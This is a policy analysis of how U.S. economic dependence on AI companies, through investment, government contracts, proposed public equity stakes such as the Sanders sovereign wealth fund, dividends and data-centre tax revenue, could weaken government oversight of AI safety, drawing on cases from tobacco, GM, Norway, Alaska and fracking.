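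A safety rule can't exempt investment as neatly as a tax can, because delaying a model lowers the return on the computers used to train it. But timing matters for safety rules as it does for taxes. Years of argument over a possible licensing law could deter more investment than the law itself, so a government that wants strict rules may do better to pass them quickly.

The restraint also depends on whether companies can go elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that governments gain bargaining power over mining and oil companies once they have invested in sites they cannot move. A finished data centre is just as hard to move. The United States has extra leverage because it controls exports of advanced chips and American developers can hardly relocate to China. A small country hoping for its first large data centre has much less leverage.

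### How much the United States depends on AI

Large American technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The report put AI investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion, about 2% of the country's output. Plans have grown since then, and figures Fortune published in October for those four companies' total capital spending in 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, though some of that goes abroad or to other uses.

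An industry can account for a much larger share of growth than of output, because growth measures only the change from one period to the next. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of output. The 92% figure overstates how much the economy needed AI. The category includes ordinary office software, and the country imports much of the equipment. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices might also have been lower, which would have encouraged other investment.

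AI also supports consumer spending through the stock market. Rising share prices have swelled the investment accounts of higher-income Americans, who then spend more, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A rule that lowered their share prices could therefore reduce household spending as well as investment.

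The boom may also fail even if regulators do nothing. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites an analysis that found the biggest cloud companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI had generated in revenue. Basu argues that President Trump and the industry have tied their fortunes together so closely that neither could disown a failure. A government in that position has a reason to protect the boom while it lasts and to rescue AI companies if it ends.

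Trump's executive order on vetting new models fits the theory of structural dependence, but other explanations fit too. Newsday (2026) reported that in May 2026 he postponed signing a similar policy because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the version he signed in June shortened the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, and quoted Politico's description of the change as a victory for the industry. If that description is right, lobbying explains at least part of the shorter review. Officials may also have feared falling behind China militarily, which would worry them even if AI added nothing to growth.

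### The government as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. These sums are small for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The deals may matter more to the agencies, because staff who have rebuilt their work around a model will find it hard to stop using it, even after someone discovers a fault. The low initial price makes this dependence more likely.

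A government may also want fewer safeguards as a customer than it would as a regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that Anthropic fell into a dispute with the Pentagon after resisting government demands to loosen its limits on military use.

The government also helps sell AI to others. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a campaign document, lists tax credits for data centres, an export programme, sales deals that officials have brokered with other countries, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centres. An official who has just persuaded a foreign government to buy American AI has a reason to play down its dangers.

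### Proposals for public ownership

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund was one of a set of policy ideas that *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a starting point for discussion. It could invest in both AI companies and the wider range of companies that use AI. The paper left policymakers and developers to work out how to finance it.

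By June, officials were discussing a plan in which developers would give up shares voluntarily. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), which mentioned stakes of 1% to 5%, Trump told reporters that the plan would make the public partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich". His advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. In *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), people familiar with the talks said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, also called a public wealth fund.

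The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed in July came out of these talks, and OpenAI hoped that other developers would give up similar shares, Axios reported. At a valuation of $1 trillion, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. But executives at Microsoft and Meta had already responded coldly to the idea in June, according to Mueller, and a source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

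Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted ten times as much and wanted it to be compulsory. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he released the text of his bill on 18 June.

| | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Stakes discussed with Trump's officials | Sanders's bill (S. 4825) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Not specified | 1% to 5% of each company | 50% of each company |
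| Source of the shares or money | For policymakers and companies to decide | Voluntary gifts of shares | A tax that companies pay in new shares |
| Control over developers | Not specified | Not specified | Full votes and seats on boards |
| Benefit to the public | A stake for every citizen | Children's accounts or a state fund | Payments to citizens, or public services |

### How Sanders's fund would work

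Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The company would have to do the same for each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes.

The tax would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from advanced AI models, AI data centres, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics. It would therefore cover chipmakers as well as developers. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

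The tax would continue for as long as a company issued shares, although the bill's supporters and critics often describe it as a single payment. For every share that the company later sold to investors or gave to employees, it would have to give one to the fund. Suppose a developer sells shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. The new investors must receive $10 billion worth of the company, and the fund must own half of the company after the sale. The existing private shareholders therefore bear the whole cost of the data centre but get only half of its value, so they gain only if it is worth more than $20 billion. If the developer borrows the money instead, the fund shares the cost, and the shareholders gain if the data centre is worth more than it costs.

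The tax would therefore encourage developers to borrow, and would slow those that rely on selling shares. Some advocates of AI safety would welcome slower investment, but a government that relies on AI for growth would not. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model suggests that investment could fall as soon as investors expected the bill to pass.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members to five-year terms from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors for each company as those shares allowed. These directors could put the commission's goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

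Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on payments to citizens or on services such as health care and housing. The bill cites Alaska, where a state oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend. The fund's half of a $1 trillion developer would be worth $500 billion, and the payout would be about $25 billion, or roughly $74 per American.

The source of that cash is less clear. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and developers currently spend their money on growth. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he did not expect normal dividends for a very long time. Providing the fund with $25 billion would take a total payout of $50 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. Commissioners might therefore come under pressure to make developers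 more profitable, whatever goals the law sets for them.

The bill sets strict rules for the commissioners. They and their close families could not own shares in the companies the tax covers. Nobody who had worked for one of these companies in the previous two years could become a commissioner, and commissioners could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes at least every three months. These rules would not cover the members of Congress who decided how to spend the payout, or the president who appointed the commissioners.

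The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That protection may not hold, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of several agencies while their lawsuits continued. The ban on bailouts also has a gap, because it stops Congress from using the fund's money to save a failing AI company but not from using other money.

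### What has happened since the summer

Neither plan has become law or a signed deal. As of July, the White House had released no details of its plan, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of the Sanders bill if it becomes law. Even a voluntary stake probably needs legislation. Congress would at least have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds, according to *AI*, an article from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes public stakes.

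On 29 September Trump signed an accord on safety, not shares, with the heads of the main AI companies. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He had not dropped the idea of government ownership, however. On 1 November the headline *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described him as interested. The Sanders bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

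### Control of developers or loyalty to them

Senator Sanders argues that voting shares and an equal number of board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt the public. On paper, the bill would give it that power. With half the votes, the fund could block anything requiring a majority, such as a merger, though it would need at least one other shareholder's support to force a change. Its directors could also ask to see test results for unreleased models.

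The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but think government ownership would work against them. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a government with AI shares would want to remove regulations, weaken competition and encourage careless use of AI. If the fund owned part of Nvidia, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, told Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable* that a stake would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever a new rule might reduce a company's profits.

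Nathan Sanders and Schneier also argue that some AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policy to be worth more to them than the shares they give up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise warns that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. But Microsoft and Meta have been cold to the idea, which counts against this explanation, since most developers should have wanted to offer a small stake if it reliably secured protection. The two companies may doubt that the protection would last, since a later government would keep the shares and could use them differently. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, opposed government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

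Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer taxes to government shareholdings, but some taxes give a government the same incentive as shares. The federal government already takes 21% of taxable corporate profits. Of every $100 in taxable profit that a developer made, it would collect $21 in tax. The 5% stake OpenAI discussed would entitle it to at most $3.95 of the remaining $79, and the 50% stake in the Sanders bill would entitle it to at most $39.50. Taxes would therefore give the government a much larger interest in a developer's profits than the 5% stake would, though a smaller one than the 50% stake.

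Shares could still influence officials more than this comparison suggests. Unprofitable developers pay little tax on profits, but their shares are already valuable. Share prices also respond to a new rule within minutes, and journalists could report the government's loss that afternoon. Tax revenue changes slowly, and few people would connect a fall to a particular rule.

American tobacco policy shows how governments can come to depend on companies for revenue without owning shares in them. In 1998 the large cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, in amounts that depended partly on how many cigarettes they sold. Five years later an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that it had misled smokers. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys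 general from more than 30 states, many of which had sued the industry in the 1990s, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

A tax on something harmful avoids part of this problem. Nathan Sanders and Schneier mention proposals to tax the energy that data centres use or the tokens (small units of text) that models process. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) add that such taxes could pay for oversight, and that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority when other bills would need 60 votes in the Senate. They also warn that companies may move taxed activity abroad and that lobbyists may capture the tax rules. An energy tax would give the government no reason to favour one developer over another or to care about share prices, but the government would still lose revenue if a safety rule slowed construction.

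Nathan Sanders and Schneier also propose an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run their own models, as Swiss researchers did with Apertus. This could show private developers that a more open model is possible. But the government would also be regulating its own models, and research on other industries gives reasons to worry about that.

### How governments regulate what they own

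The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private operators in "When Governments Regulate Governments" (2016), using American records on air pollution from power plants and hospitals and on drinking water quality. Publicly owned plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to break the Clean Air Act than private ones, and public water utilities had about 14% more violations of health standards. Regulators were also less likely to penalise the public operators. Konisky and Teodoro explain that a fine on a city utility only moves money from one public budget to another, and that a city can ask politicians for relief more easily than a company can.

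This is good evidence that public ownership can weaken enforcement, but it concerns organisations that governments own outright and most of which don't seek profit. A listed developer in which the government held 5% would still have private shareholders who would lose money from a fine. The findings apply more closely to a public AI model than to OpenAI's proposed stake.

State-owned tobacco companies seek profit, and the governments that own them vary in how strictly they regulate tobacco. In China, one organisation working under two names runs the national tobacco company and regulates tobacco. It makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and Chinese packets carry no picture warnings. Japan's finance ministry supervises the tobacco industry and owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and Japanese packets also carry only written warnings. Thailand's finance ministry owns a cigarette manufacturer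 too, but in 2019 Thailand became the first Asian country to require plain packaging. Its health ministry led that effort, with help from a public health foundation funded by a surcharge on tobacco and alcohol taxes. Thailand is the strictest of the three, and the officials who led its effort did not run the tobacco business, but three countries are too few to prove that this separation leads to stricter regulation.

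General Motors is a closer parallel for a large government stake in a private company. The US Treasury took a 61% stake in 2009, after GM's bankruptcy, and sold its last shares in December 2013. The Treasury promised to vote only on major matters such as the choice of directors. During those years the government made fuel-economy standards much stricter, including for GM. Regulators missed an ignition fault in GM cars that later investigations linked to 124 deaths, and GM began its recall only after the Treasury had sold its stake. But regulators had already decided against an investigation in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so ownership cannot explain the whole failure.

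Critics also suspected the government of treating GM's rivals too harshly. In 2010 it fined Toyota about $49 million for reporting safety defects late. Toyota's floor mats and sticking pedals were real dangers, so the fines are weak evidence of bias. Still, a Toyota executive could reasonably wonder whether a government that owned part of GM would judge the case fairly, and such doubts can make a company less willing to share information with regulators.

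Nathan Sanders and Schneier say that dependence on oil companies has held back Norway's climate policy, but they give no data, and the country's record is mixed. Norway's wealth fund holds more than $2 trillion, according to Zuckerman. The fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the companies it invests in. The state depends on oil mainly through its 67% stake in the oil company Equinor, its direct ownership of oil fields and a 78% tax on petroleum profits.

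Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore platforms since 1991, and in 2004 it separated its offshore safety regulator from the agency that manages its oil. But it still licenses new exploration, and other countries burn most of the oil and gas it produces. This fits the earlier model of ownership, in which even a country that shares profits widely has little reason to limit harm abroad.

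In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the country's fund excludes companies for unethical conduct, until a commission could revise them. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. This is direct evidence that large technology holdings can lead a government to loosen a rule, even in a country known for managing its fund carefully. However, the rule concerned the fund's investments and not AI safety.

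The US government paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, which would make the stake worth about $44 billion. Few safety rules apply to Intel, so the case is more relevant to concerns about favouritism than to concerns about lax regulation. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, told Chalfant that companies competing for Pentagon contracts already feared losing to rivals in which the government held a stake.

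A deal with Nvidia is more worrying. The government bought no shares, but it gained a financial interest in relaxing one of its own security rules. Officials had restricted sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling one such chip there in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to sales of a more powerful one for 25%. Trump had reasons besides the revenue, including trade talks with China and Nvidia's argument that Chinese buyers should keep relying on American technology.

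The Chinese government invests heavily in AI and regulates it strictly. Of the Chinese AI companies that received both state and private venture capital, 71% got the state's money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Since 2023, China has also required developers to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. These assessments focus heavily on political content. A government can evidently restrict companies it helps to fund when its own control is at stake, but it might not do the same to protect the public or other countries.

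### Choosing a design

Nonvoting shares stop officials from running a company for political ends, but they give the government a reason to want higher profits without any new power to make a developer safer. Voting shares offer the control that Senator Sanders wants, though a president could also use them to punish critics or win favours. When the Treasury held shares in GM, it voted only on major matters, which limited political interference. A similar rule for AI developers could let the government vote only on safety.

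Spreading a fund's money across more companies reduces favouritism. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told Chalfant that he did not want the government tied to one developer when a better one might appear. But the government would still have a conflict of interest over safety rules that apply to all developers, as would an official who holds shares in every developer.

A fund that owned shares across the entire economy would also bear some of AI's harm, since a cyberattack that damaged hospitals and banks would lower the value of its other shares. OpenAI's proposal would partly create such a fund. The benefit is limited while AI companies dominate the stock market, because even a fund that copied the S&P 500 would have more than 40% of its money in large technology companies with AI businesses. Investing abroad, as Norway does, would separate the American government from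 the companies it regulates, but would give citizens little share in American AI.

A single owner of several rival developers could also affect how fast they race. American Action Forum objects that government directors on every board would manage the industry as a whole, which would weaken competition and slow innovation. Less racing could make AI safer, but the Sanders bill would give up much of this advantage because it forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates how competing companies behave. This might prevent the commission from asking two developers to delay dangerous models at the same time.

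Separating the fund from the regulator has the best support from experience in other industries, but the United States has not done this. Lutnick has negotiated government stakes in several companies, and Trump also put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models, according to Mueller. She suggested that those controls could become a step towards public equity. A company that needs an official's permission to sell its product will find it hard to refuse that official's request for shares. The Sanders bill would place its commission inside the Treasury, whose secretary influenced the order on vetting models. Even if the fund were fully independent, Congress would still both spend the payout and write the safety laws.

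Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. For AI safety, the case for public ownership depends on whether the public's representatives would use their votes to restrain a profitable company. Neither the GM nor the Intel stake was designed to test this.

### Enforcement despite dependence

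The American government depended heavily on AI growth in 2026, yet it acted against leading developers. NOTUS reported that the government took AI safety more seriously after the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find security flaws alarmed intelligence officials. It then held back OpenAI's newest model and restricted two of Anthropic's. Structural dependence evidently constrains governments less when officials see an immediate threat to national security, and perhaps also when a restriction lasts only weeks and doesn't disrupt long-term investment plans.

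The administration also said that it had no plans for a financial backstop for the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). This followed remarks in November 2025 by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that raised the prospect of federal support. Refusing a rescue would be harder if a large developer were about to fail than it was during a boom, and harder still if the government owned part of that developer.

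The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The commission acted under its existing powers while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news could have hurt the sale.

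This is real but limited evidence that governments can act against an industry on which growth depends. A subpoena is a demand for information, and the commission has not announced any penalty. Consumer protection law covers misleading claims and unfair treatment of customers better than it covers catastrophic risks to people who never use a product. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic for most of the year, so pressure on that company may partly reflect politics. That explains less about the pressure on OpenAI, which was on better terms with Trump's officials and was offering the government shares. If the government accepts shares in OpenAI and not in Anthropic, the commission's later treatment of the two companies would provide one of the few direct comparisons available.

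## Citizens as shareholders, dividend recipients and neighbours of data centres

Officials and legislators answer to voters, so a financial tie between voters and AI developers could weaken oversight even if no official owned any shares. Many Americans already own a little of the industry through retirement accounts. Some live in counties where data centres pay for much of the school budget. If Congress created a public wealth fund, everyone might receive a dividend.

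These stakes are small for any one person, but researchers who gave people stakes of about $50 found that their political views changed, mostly for reasons other than protecting the money. Under the earlier model of a safety rule, $50 of shares should not make a voter any more lenient. An American's proportionate stake in a $1 trillion industry was about $2,900 in that model, and a selfish person with less than that wanted stricter rules than society needs.

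### What happens when people receive shares

In the spring of 2016 the political scientist Yotam Margalit and the economist Moses Shayo gave people in England £50 each to invest over six weeks. *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), an early draft of their study, describes how they randomly divided a national sample of 2,703 people into four groups. A group of 1,560 invested the money in real companies, 311 chose among shares with pretend money, 312 invested real money in assets whose value followed the ratings of American baseball teams, and a control group of 520 invested nothing. Investors made a new decision each week and lost a tenth of their portfolio if they missed one. Everyone answered questions about politics before and afterwards, in surveys that looked unconnected with the investment study.

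People who invested in real shares moved to the right on economic fairness, redistribution and the role of luck in success. *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, a VoxEU summary by Margalit and Shayo, puts the shift at 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The investors also became about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting people invest their National Insurance savings in the stock market. They moved to the right on regulating and taxing markets, but their views on spending for the unemployed did not change. Most of the shift in values remained a year later.

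Whether a person's shares had gained or lost value made little difference. Left-wing voters moved further than right-wing ones. The published article, *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021), attributes the change to growing familiarity with markets and less distrust of them. The groups with pretend money and baseball assets showed no clear shift, which suggests that both real companies and real money mattered. However, the draft's estimate for pretend money is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of real shares.

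Shayo had already tried this method with the economist Saumitra Jha before the Israeli election of March 2015. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports that they assigned 1,036 Jewish voters assets worth about $50 or $100 and compared them with 309 who got none. Most of the 1,036 were assigned either Israeli or Palestinian assets, such as shares in a bank or a telephone company, and the rest were assigned vouchers for buying assets. The 1,036 voters could trade every week for up to seven weeks. The main division in Israeli politics is over the conflict with the Palestinians. Peace initiatives tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so owners of either kind of asset had a small financial reason to support such initiatives.

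Among the voters assigned assets, 30.9% chose parties that favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8% of the control group. Parties sceptical of talks received 31.2% of the votes in the asset group and 35.8% in the control group, although this difference is statistically weaker. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects.

Jha and Shayo think that following the market taught people about the economic risks of conflict. The investors became more likely to expect that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, and more willing to accept specific concessions to get one. Self-interest does not explain the result well. A $100 stake had hardly more effect than a $50 one. Jha and Shayo also closed about a third of the portfolios before election day, and the people who had held them changed their votes at least as much as those who were still invested. In a supplement to the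 published article, Jha and Shayo (2019) caution that people who knew they would finish early may have been more willing to take part, which could have strengthened the effect in that group.

Evidence from Finland concerns larger holdings and real elections. Finns who wanted a landline used to buy a certificate of part-ownership in their local telephone company. In 1998 and 1999, three of the country's 17 customer-owned telephone companies listed on the stock market, and their customers' certificates became shares. About 120,000 people who had owned no listed shares before became shareholders this way, according to the working paper *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013). Each certificate became shares worth €262 to €3,088, depending on the company.

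The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* found that the right-of-centre share of the vote then rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas. The new shareholders owned the same assets as before in a different legal form, so the change had not simply made them richer. They also had little to gain from lower taxes. The working paper estimates that a one-percentage-point cut in the tax rate would have been worth about 60 cents a year to each of them. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that owning listed shares drew people's attention to economic issues and led them to think about politics as investors.

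This study compares postal areas rather than individuals, and only three companies converted. One of them served Helsinki, so another political change in the capital could explain part of the shift. The economists reduced this problem by comparing the areas with others that had similar populations and voting trends.

### What carries over to AI safety rules

None of these studies involved AI or a safety rule for the companies whose shares people owned. But they show that a stake too small to matter financially can change a person's politics, an effect that the model of the safety rule leaves out. The change can also last after the stake is gone, so a voter who sells AI shares may keep a shareholder's outlook.

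The effect of owning AI shares on people's views is harder to predict. The English investors became less favourable to regulation, and voters with AI shares might become less keen on safety rules. The Israeli investors became more concerned about a danger to the whole economy and more willing to make sacrifices to reduce it. AI shareholders may react like the English investors if they see testing requirements as a burden on business, or like the Israelis if they think an AI disaster would damage every company. Most people know little about the cost of testing or the chance of a disaster, so their reaction could depend heavily on what the financial press tells them about AI.

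The effect probably also depends on how often people think about their shares. The English and Israeli investors had to make a decision every week, whereas many people do not know which companies their pension holds. The Finnish shareholders did not have to trade, and about 80% kept their shares for years, but they could easily follow the listed company's share price.

For the same reason, the form of public ownership may matter as much as its size. The Treasury's idea of putting AI shares into investment accounts for children would give parents a balance to watch. This arrangement is closer to the one in these experiments than a state fund that spends its returns on health care would be, even if both owned the same number of shares.

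### The Alaska dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. Every adult and child who has lived there for at least a year receives the same amount. The payment was $3,284 in 2022. It had fallen to $1,000 by 2025, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). Legislators now decide how much to pay, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

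Alaskans have defended the dividend against other uses of the money. In 1999 the governor and most of the legislature's majority party supported a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. About 82% of voters rejected it in an advisory vote, according to preliminary results in Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)* reproduces the ballot question, which asked about using earnings only after the state had paid the dividends. The plan would still have reduced future payments, and voters seem to have understood this.

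In 2016 Governor Bill Walker made the first cut to Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, from $2,052 to $1,022. Advocates of such payments had believed that recipients would stop politicians from taking the money, and the Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) noted that the cut tested this belief. The dividend has risen and fallen since then, and using the fund for other purposes has remained risky for politicians. In 2018 the legislature began using the fund to pay for government, and several members who had supported doing so lost their seats.

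In a survey a year after Walker's cut, 1,004 Alaskan voters were asked to choose between ending the dividend and introducing an income tax, if the state had to do one or the other. Most preferred the tax, including 72% of those with household incomes under $50,000 and 58% of those with more than $100,000, according to BIEN, a network that promotes research on basic income. Poorer households would usually gain from that choice, because the dividend is the same for everyone and would exceed what they paid in income tax. The high support among richer households is harder to explain by self-interest alone. The survey results also suggested that support for choosing the tax had grown since 1984.

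The dividend seems to have changed what Alaskans want from their state budget. Apparently no study has examined whether it changed their views on oil, which would be the closer parallel to AI safety. Alaskans have often sided with the oil industry. In 2020, for example, about 58% of voters rejected a tax increase on the state's largest oil fields. But oil also provides jobs and about a third of the state's revenue, and the companies spent heavily against the measure, so the dividend's effect on the vote is unclear.

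The link between oil rules and Alaska's dividend is also fairly weak, because the fund has about $83 billion in investments and its earnings do not depend mainly on this year's drilling. Residents do sometimes see a direct connection. Juneau Independent (2026) reported that $200 of their $1,200 payment in 2026 came from extra revenue after the Iran war raised oil prices. A fund that owned shares in AI developers would be more closely tied to the rules for those developers, but it would pay much less. The Sanders fund would pay about $74 per American from a $1 trillion developer, which is less than a tenth of Alaska's lowest recent dividend.

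A dividend might also affect oversight by making people less attentive to politics. Some political scientists argue that governments that rely on oil revenue and distribute part of it face less scrutiny from their citizens. The evidence from Alaska is mixed. *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2022) compared Alaska with the other states from 1978 to 2000 and found that turnout rose after the dividend began. Over the whole period, each additional $1,000 of dividend was associated with a 4.3 percentage point increase in turnout. Because only one state paid a dividend, it is difficult to separate the effect of the payment from the effects of other changes in Alaska at the time.

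Loeffler also cites a study by Paasha Mahdavi that found the opposite for an earlier Alaskan payment to long-resident older people. Those approved for it before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. Mahdavi's study had a small sample and covered one election, so the larger study is probably a better guide to a payment that everyone receives each year. Neither study tested whether voters became more lenient towards the industry that provided the money.

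People may not even notice a payment. Canada and Switzerland have returned carbon tax revenue to residents. The survey study *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* found that few people in either country knew much about the rebates and many underestimated the amount. Telling people their true rebate raised support for the tax only modestly in Switzerland, and may have lowered it among Conservative voters in Canada. Party loyalty explained people's views of the rebates better than the money did. Americans are also divided by party, so they might judge an AI dividend partly by which president created it.

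### Counties that depend on data centres

Some communities already receive far more from AI than a national dividend would pay. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. They make up 71% of the county's business property, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). They also generate almost half of its property tax revenue, which has let the county spend more on schools while lowering its tax rate on homes, according to *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, a post on the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion.

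The county taxes data centres' computers at $4.15 per $100 of value and their land and buildings at $0.805, Blue Ridge Leader reported. Computers lose most of their value within a few years, so the revenue lasts only if operators keep buying new ones. The county created a reserve in 2023 to guard against swings in this revenue, and its proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would add $47.7 million to it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

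Neighbouring Prince William County has quickly become dependent on data centre taxes. Data centres there paid $293.7 million in taxes in 2024, 77% more than the year before, according to Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). The county expected $549.7 million in the 2027 budget year, up from about $52 million in 2020. The 2027 figure is roughly 28% of the tax revenue in the county's general fund, Potomac Local reported. More than half of the county's general revenue goes to schools.

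A county cannot set safety standards for AI models, but its officials can lobby the state legislature and Congress. Because the county taxes the computers in its data centres, they would have a reason to oppose any rule that led developers to buy fewer. A short delay before the release of a model would hardly affect the county's tax revenue, because the computers would stay where they are, but a limit on the computing power used for training could reduce it a great deal.

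The revenue that data centres bring does not seem to make residents loyal to the industry. In 2023 Democratic primary voters in Prince William removed the chair of the county board, Ann Wheeler, who had supported a huge data centre development called the Digital Gateway. In March 2025 Loudoun's board ended automatic approval of data centres in much of the county. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* calls the state's tax breaks for the industry corporate welfare. Loudoun's revenue from the industry may even make such demands safer, since it comes from companies that have already built there and cannot easily move.

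Opposition is common elsewhere too. In one survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Some local governments have paused construction, including St. Charles, Missouri, which did so for a year in August 2025. Nearly all the local ballot measures of 2026 also went against data centres, although many of the places that held them may have had little data centre revenue to lose.

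Residents live with the noise from data centres and fear higher electricity bills, but they may never connect the data centres with the lower tax rate they help fund. County officials see the revenue every time they write a budget. Local dependence on this revenue therefore probably affects officials more than voters, except for residents who can sell their land.

The Digital Gateway shows how much land sales can affect local politics. Many of the project's strongest supporters were homeowners who expected to sell to developers at several times the usual price. Pete Candland, a county supervisor who had opposed data centres in the area, agreed in 2022 to sell his own home for the project. He said his family did not want to be surrounded by data centres once their neighbours had sold. He recused himself from decisions about the project and resigned later that year. His explanation is plausible,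 but his constituents lost an opponent of the project on the board.

### Evidence from the fracking boom

Studies of fracking, which extracts gas and oil by breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid, offer better evidence on how local money affects politics. American landowners often own the gas beneath their land and can lease it to a drilling company for a fee and a share of the revenue. The sociologist Jeffrey Jacquet surveyed landowners in northern Pennsylvania and reported in 2012 that those who earned money from gas generally viewed drilling more favourably.

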